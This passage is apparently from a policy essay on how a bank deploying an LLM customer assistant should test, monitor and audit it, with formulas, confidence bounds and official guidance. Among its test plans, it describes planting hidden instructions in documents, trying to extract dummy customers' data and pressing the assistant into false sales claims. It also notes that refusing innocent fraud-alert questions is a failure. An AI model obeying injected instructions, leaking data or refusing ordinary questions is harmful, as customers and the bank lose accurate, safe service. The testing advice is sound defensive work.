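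Only supervisors can deal with the risk that many banks' systems fail together because they depend on the same model. The registers required by the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already show authorities which technology suppliers financial firms use, including some subcontractors. An American supervisor could ask each bank which foundation model, version and host its important systems use, then count how many of those systems would fail together. Banks would first have to get this information from their vendors.

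## What a deployer should check for itself

A supervisor could tell the hypothetical bank how many of its competitors run the same model, but not whether the bank's own assistant states overdraft fees correctly. The bank has to check that itself. It can't test everything, so it needs a way to decide which assumptions are worth testing. It also needs a routine for keeping the results up to date.

### When a test is worth its cost

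A test is useful if the model is unfit for the job and the test reveals it. But a wrong result might lead the bank to reject a sound model. The decision to test depends on six quantities, shown here with invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the model is unfit | 0.05 |
| d | Chance that the test catches an unfit model | 0.8 |
| L | Loss the bank avoids by rejecting an unfit model | $2 million |
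| f | Chance that a sound model fails the test | 0.1 |
| B | Benefit the bank loses by rejecting a sound model | $300,000 |
| c | Cost of the test | To be decided |

If the bank would otherwise launch the assistant untested, it should run the test when

qdL − (1 − q)fB > c.

With these values, the test avoids an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × $2 million, or $80,000. False alarms cost an average of 0.95 × 0.1 × $300,000, or $28,500. The bank should therefore be willing to pay up to $51,500 for the test.

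This figure depends heavily on q, the chance that the model is unfit, which the bank can only guess. If q were 10 per cent, the test would be worth $133,000, but at 2 per cent it would be worth only $2,600. Below about 1.8 per cent, the bank would do better to skip even a free test, because the test would reject too many sound models.

In practice, a bank that got a bad result would probably investigate before dropping the assistant. If the investigation cut false alarms from 10 to 2 per cent and missed no real faults, the value of the test would rise to $74,300.

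The bank also has to decide whose losses to count. If few customers ask for refunds, an unfit assistant might cost the bank only $200,000. The formula then gives minus $20,500, so a bank that counted only its own losses would not test.

The size of the loss also depends on what the assistant can do. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), the shared testing framework for UK government departments, recommends testing in proportion to the possible harm. A tool that corrects typos needs much less testing than one that diagnoses illness. The bank should redo the calculation if it lets the assistant block cards as well as answer questions.

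### Assumptions and evidence

The bank's first job is to write down its assumptions in a form that a test could prove wrong. For example, it could write that the assistant, running on Claude Fable 5.1 with the vendor's current system prompt and the November fee schedule, answers at least 98.5 per cent of customers' fee questions correctly, rather than that "the assistant knows our fees", which is too vague to test.

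The bank should choose that percentage before it sees any results. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, puts this decision in the first step of testing. IMDA doesn't think one pass mark could suit every application, because a medical diagnosis tool has to be more accurate than a general enquiry service.

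IMDA concentrates on five risks: wrong answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and malicious prompts. The bank can use these to look for gaps in its own list. Its original seven assumptions left out data leaks, although the bank does assume that the assistant won't tell one customer about another's account. They also left out bias, which matters less for questions about fees but would matter a great deal if the assistant began to judge loan applications.

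The bank should next compare each assumption with the developer's evidence. It can mostly rely on a published result if the model version, configuration, limit and test all match its own situation. If they match only in part, it should run its own test. If the developer has reported a failure, the bank should assume that the failure applies to its own deployment until its own tests suggest otherwise. It should ask the vendor for any missing results before it signs the contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

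| The bank assumes that the assistant | Does the developer's evidence match? | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | Mostly | Rely on it, with a spot check |
| Refuses them with the vendor's prompt and the bank's documents | In part | Put a public set of harmful requests to the finished assistant |
| Ignores instructions hidden in text | In part | Plant such instructions in test documents |
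| States fees correctly | No | Test it on customers' questions |
| Tells customers nothing false | The evidence is unfavourable | Check the vendor's prompt for sales claims, then press the assistant to make some |
| Keeps customers' data private | No | Set up dummy accounts and try to extract their details |
| Will behave the same next month | No test can settle this | Fix the version and repeat the tests |

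### Testing the finished assistant

The bank should test the complete assistant, with the vendor's prompt, the bank's documents and all the filters in place. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) noted that much current testing covers the safety of foundation models rather than the reliability of the finished application. Connecting a model to a firm's data and systems adds places where something can go wrong.

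IMDA suggests starting with the application's final answers and examining its parts if those answers are poor. If the assistant quotes the wrong overdraft fee, for example, staff can check which page the retrieval software found. If it was last year's fee schedule, the bank needs to fix the search or delete the old page. If it was the correct schedule, the fault is probably in the model or the system prompt.

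Before launch, the bank can draw test cases from customer emails and call-centre records, once staff have removed personal details. These make better tests than questions the project team invents, because real customers misspell things, ask two questions at once and leave out which account they mean. The bank should add questions that the assistant ought to decline, such as one about another bank's mortgages. It should also include innocent questions that sound suspicious, because an assistant that refuses to discuss a fraud alert is little use to the customer who received it.

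Public benchmarks can save some of this work. IMDA lists several for undesirable content and malicious prompts, but none for data leaks, because those depend on what information the application can access.

An AI model can grade the answers cheaply, but the bank should check the grades. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from countries including the UK and US, recommends comparing an automated grader with human judgements on a representative sample. The network also warns that testers who automate grading may end up measuring whatever a machine can easily score. The bank would then be checking whether the fee was right but not whether a worried customer could understand the answer.

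A deployer can check the grader by changing the fee in each of 50 correct answers and counting how many the grader marks as wrong.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the assistant answers 300 questions without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The bank can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rough rule, if there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is 3/*n*.

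| Independent trials | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

A small test can also be too strict. The bank tolerates an error rate of 1.5 per cent, and one mistake in 300 questions puts the upper limit just above that, so the bank would have to require a perfect score to be 95 per cent confident. But an assistant with a true error rate of only 0.5 per cent would pass just 22 per cent of the time. With 1,000 questions, the bank could accept up to eight mistakes with the same confidence, and the same assistant would pass 93 per cent of the time. A larger test therefore lowers f in the formula as well as raising c.

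These limits apply only if the trials are independent. If the bank asks ten questions in thirty wordings each, it has 300 answers but perhaps not much more than ten independent trials, because a fault that affects one wording of a question will often affect the others. In the worst case, the answers amount to only ten trials, and a perfect score would leave an upper limit of 26 per cent. NIST, the US government's standards agency, has published a statistical approach that might help with such data. NIST tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

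The sample also has to include enough of the customers the bank worries about. If 2 per cent of questions concern student accounts, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if the assistant gets all six right, its error rate on student accounts could be as high as 39 per cent. The bank should test groups like this separately.

Grading errors raise the upper limit on the error rate further. If the grader misses one in five wrong answers and reports no mistakes in 300 answers, the upper limit is about 1.25 per cent.

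No realistic test will find a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations, since that would take about 300,000 trials. The bank has to limit the damage instead, for example by requiring staff to approve any refund above a certain amount. Random sampling also can't measure the danger from a fraudster, who won't ask typical questions and will keep trying until something works. To measure that danger, the bank needs people who deliberately try to break the assistant.

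### Versions and repeat tests

A test result applies to the system as it was when tested. The bank should therefore ask the vendor to keep the model version fixed and record everything else that could affect the answers: the system prompt, the documents, the settings, the filters and the host. Boban warns that without version control, teams can't reproduce a fault or track quality over time. He recommends retesting whenever the model, its data or the software around it changes.

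The bank should rerun all its tests when the model version or system prompt changes, because either could affect any answer. If it changes only one fee, it could rerun the questions about that fee and a few dozen others.

It should put the same questions to the old and new versions. Suppose 300 questions give these results.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 286 | 9 |
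| Old version wrong | 1 | 4 |

The old version made 5 mistakes and the new one 13. The comparison depends on the ten questions that only one version answered correctly, and on nine of them that was the old version. If the two versions were equally good, a split this uneven in either direction would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. If the bank had used different questions for each version, the same totals would have been weaker evidence, because one set might have been harder. Staff can also read the nine new mistakes to see whether they all concern the same product.

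If the bank stays on an old version, it misses improvements, including better defences against malicious prompts. The developer will also eventually retire that version, so the bank should schedule its next full test well before then.

Sometimes the bank may have to switch before it has finished testing. The Federal Reserve and OCC accept that an urgent need can justify using a model before validation is complete, if the bank discloses the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. They wrote this for other kinds of model, but it would suit the assistant too. For the first week on a new version, the bank could let the assistant answer simple questions and send anything about disputed payments to staff.

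### Monitoring and rehearsal

After launch, the monthly check of 400 answers described earlier would tell the bank whether the assistant still gets its facts right. Other problems need other measures. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, divide monitoring into six kinds. For the bank, they would cover roughly these questions:

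- Does the assistant still give correct answers?
- Is the service running reliably?
- Do customers understand the answers?
- Is anyone attacking or misusing it?
- Does it comply with the law?
- What wider effects does it have on people?

Rao and colleagues based their report on 87 papers and three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that there were no agreed standards for this work and that vendors release new features faster than customers can check them. One said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The bank can't buy an established method, but it can answer the first two questions with ordinary sampling and service logs, though probably not the last.

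Privacy also limits what the bank can check. Reviewing conversations is the best way to find wrong answers, but the conversations contain customers' financial details. The bank could remove names and account numbers before review, though this would make some answers harder to check.

Boban suggests measuring how often staff override an AI system, since a high rate may point to poor performance or a lack of trust. A low rate may mean that the system is good or that staff have stopped checking it. The bank could find out which by including in the monthly sample a few answers that it knows are wrong.

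The last job is to rehearse losing access to the model, which happened to customers when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026. Boban recommends having an emergency stop and a manual fallback, and measuring how long a shutdown takes. He also points out that staff can lose the skills they need to take over.

A rehearsal may show that the fallback wouldn't work. If the assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day and each would take an employee six minutes, the bank needs 200 extra staff hours a day, or nearly 30 people. Few call centres have that many to spare. The bank might instead show customers a plain list of fees and keep its staff for urgent problems such as stolen cards.

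The bank should also run its full set of tests on a replacement model in advance. A second model may share some of the first one's mistakes, but it still helps in an outage if the bank already knows that it works with the vendor's prompt.

### What to leave to others

The bank shouldn't test whether Claude could help someone make a biological weapon. It has neither the expertise nor a safe way to judge the answers. The formula also gives it little reason to try. L is the loss the bank avoids by rejecting the model, and rejecting it would prevent almost none of this harm because a terrorist could use the same model elsewhere.

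This would change if the bank fine-tuned an open-weight model and released the result to the public. The new model might have weaker safeguards than the original, and the bank would need specialist help to test it.

Developers often bring in outside testers for these severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what these testers do for the forum's member companies. They may repeat the developer's tests, especially where a result was surprising or close to a danger threshold. They may also test the conclusion with different methods, or supply knowledge that the developer lacks, some of it classified. The forum represents developers, so it has an interest in making these arrangements look good, but it acknowledges that few organisations can do the work and that results are hard to compare.

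In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors check developers' safety and security claims using information the public can't see, such as a model's internals, interviews with staff and governance records. These auditors could find out whether a developer had softened or withheld a bad result, which a bank can't do by reading a system card.

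Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend this level for frontier AI generally. The second level gives auditors more access, so they rely less on the company's word, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible.

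An audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks" as the model, the software around it or its users change. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. A buyer who relies on an audit should therefore check its date, the model version it covered and its level of assurance. Even a perfect audit of Anthropic wouldn't cover the vendor's prompt or the bank's fees.

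Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing. They do recognise that it is a problem when auditors depend on the companies they audit, and that this contributed to the failure of credit ratings. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

Central testers can also prevent models from memorising the questions. In 2026 NIST started a programme that tests submitted models on data their developers haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme will focus at first on models that process images as well as text, so it won't help much with the bank's assistant yet.

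### The shared laboratories that never opened

American health care nearly built a national system of shared testing. At the end of 2023, leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of hospitals and technology companies, proposed a network of "assurance labs". CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, promoted a plan for about 30 labs covering different regions and populations.

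Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* quotes Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, as saying he knew of no American health system capable of the necessary validation. Most hospitals with predictive models were already reporting local tests, so he presumably meant something more demanding. An executive at Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres, told Axios that its testing took a great deal of work, which smaller systems could hardly sustain.

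CHAI abandoned the plan in early 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that in October 2024, about 80 people from member organisations were still discussing who the customers would be and who would pay. Anderson later called the idea a misstep. He had expected doctors and nurses to want models tested before buying them, but they were more interested in monitoring models already in use. One of the country's richest hospitals told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

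Trump administration officials attacked CHAI in October 2025 as an unaccountable "quasi-regulatory" body, but according to Anderson the labs had already collapsed. They more likely collapsed because no one had settled who would pay.

Smaller testing schemes have survived. BeeKeeper AI, a company working with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), tests heart-failure algorithms from different vendors in a secure system, using anonymised records from two medical schools, Icahn and Morehouse. Other groups now offer certification. Fierce Healthcare reported that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched its certification programme in June 2026.

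Even with a full network of laboratories, hospitals would still have had some checking to do. Axios gives the example of an algorithm that was trained on data from patients in Boston and might not work in Santa Fe. A good result from a Boston laboratory should lower a Santa Fe hospital's estimate of q, but a local test may still be worthwhile.

### Waste and cost

If 50 banks use the same vendor's assistant, it is wasteful for each of them to test behaviour that is the same for all of them, such as its refusal to write a threatening letter.

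Fifty banks would learn more by dividing the work. If each tried 300 different harmful requests and they pooled the results, no failures in 15,000 trials would put the upper limit on the failure rate for such requests at 0.02 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a bank on its own. If they all used the same 300 requests, they would learn little more than one bank could. Each bank would still have to test the model on its own fees, because no other bank has the same fee schedule.

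The harder objection is that small firms can't afford to test. A bank a twentieth the size of the one in the first example might lose $100,000 from an unfit assistant and gain $15,000 from a sound one. If the other values stay the same, it should pay no more than $2,575 for a test. Forty such banks could together justify spending $103,000, enough for a much better test of the parts they share.

A useful local test may still fit the small bank's budget. Computing costs little. IBM's *AI's new benchmark rule* describes researchers who recreated seven sections of a well-known benchmark for under $15 in total and got the same ranking of models. The main expense is people's time. If an employee needs three minutes to check each answer, 300 answers take 15 hours. Writing the questions and correct answers might take another 30 hours. At $50 an hour, the whole test would cost $2,250, just within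 the limit.

A firm that can't manage even this can give the assistant less to do. For example, the assistant could send customers a link to the fee schedule instead of stating the fee, which leaves much less to test.

A deployer could also pay a specialist to check the model. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, which includes testing, auditing and related services. But it also reports that the quality of their services is unclear. The national accreditation body had not accredited any of the organisations behind the existing certificates of competence, and assurance firms say that clients often withhold the information they need. The government has set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and intends to develop a recognised profession.

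A small firm that pays someone else to test a model has to decide whether to trust the tester, much as it would otherwise have to decide whether to trust the developer. It should at least ask to see the test questions, the number of failures and a sample of the graded answers, because a certificate alone is another safety claim that the firm hasn't checked.

Small banks could also jointly ask their vendor to pay for shared tests and to let an outsider choose the questions. If they set up their own pool instead, they might share the results only with members that contribute, since each bank would otherwise be tempted to leave the work to the others.

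### Publishing results

Firms often announce that they have adopted a model, and a few announce that they have tested it. Publishing the test results would help other buyers more, because they could learn from the evidence instead of only copying the firm's choice.

A useful notice could be short. The bank might report that in November it put 1,000 customer questions to a named version of the vendor's assistant, running on Fable 5.1, and that seven answers were wrong. It might add that five of the seven were about student accounts, so it now sends all questions on that topic to staff. Another bank could use this notice to decide what to check in its own system.

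Some organisations have begun to share their testing methods. In a pilot, the AI Verify Foundation matched 17 firms that deploy AI with 16 specialist testers, from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions, and drew lessons from their work. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a test of Singapore Airlines' search assistant, carried out with IMDA, so that others could reuse the approach. Resaro sells such tests, but readers can judge the method for themselves.

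Voluntary publication is biased because firms will be keener to publish good results than bad ones. A pool of banks could reduce this bias by having members register each test before they run it and report every result, even when they decide not to adopt the model. Lawyers may resist, because a published failure could become evidence in a lawsuit. The pool could partly address this concern by removing the bank's name from each report while keeping the model version, configuration and numbers.

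The members should also keep some of their questions private, as the International Network suggests, so that developers can't train models on them.

### Official guidance in Britain and the United States

The bank doesn't have to invent all of this. The UK government and NIST have both published material that deployers can use.

| Guidance | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Boban's framework (UK) | Testing from planning to retirement, including systems bought from suppliers | Published in 2025; departments can adapt it |
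| NIST AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmark tests and reporting the results | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues | Gaps and obstacles in monitoring | Published in March 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Building a customised assessment in four stages | Draft; comments closed in October 2026 |

Boban's British framework is closer to a complete procedure. It covers preparation, testing, launch, monitoring and shutdown, with examples of measures for each. Boban wrote it for public services, but a bank would need to change little of it. It is less helpful on how to tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance.

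NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names deployers among its intended readers. It suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they can't answer every question. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also from NIST, is more ambitious, since it is meant to help an organisation design an assessment around its own goals. It is still a draft, and a small firm might find the method hard to apply without help.

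The two countries also worked together on the International Network's guide of July 2026, which builds on NIST's draft. The guide explains how to choose a test, run it and find errors in it, mainly for tests of what a model can do. It doesn't cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents or how to interpret results. Those are among the subjects the bank most needs advice on once its assistant can block cards.

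For an assistant that only answers questions, IMDA's kit is probably the best place to start, because IMDA wrote it for finished applications of this kind. IMDA and Boban both leave the pass mark to the organisation, so the bank still has to decide how many wrong answers about overdrafts it will accept.
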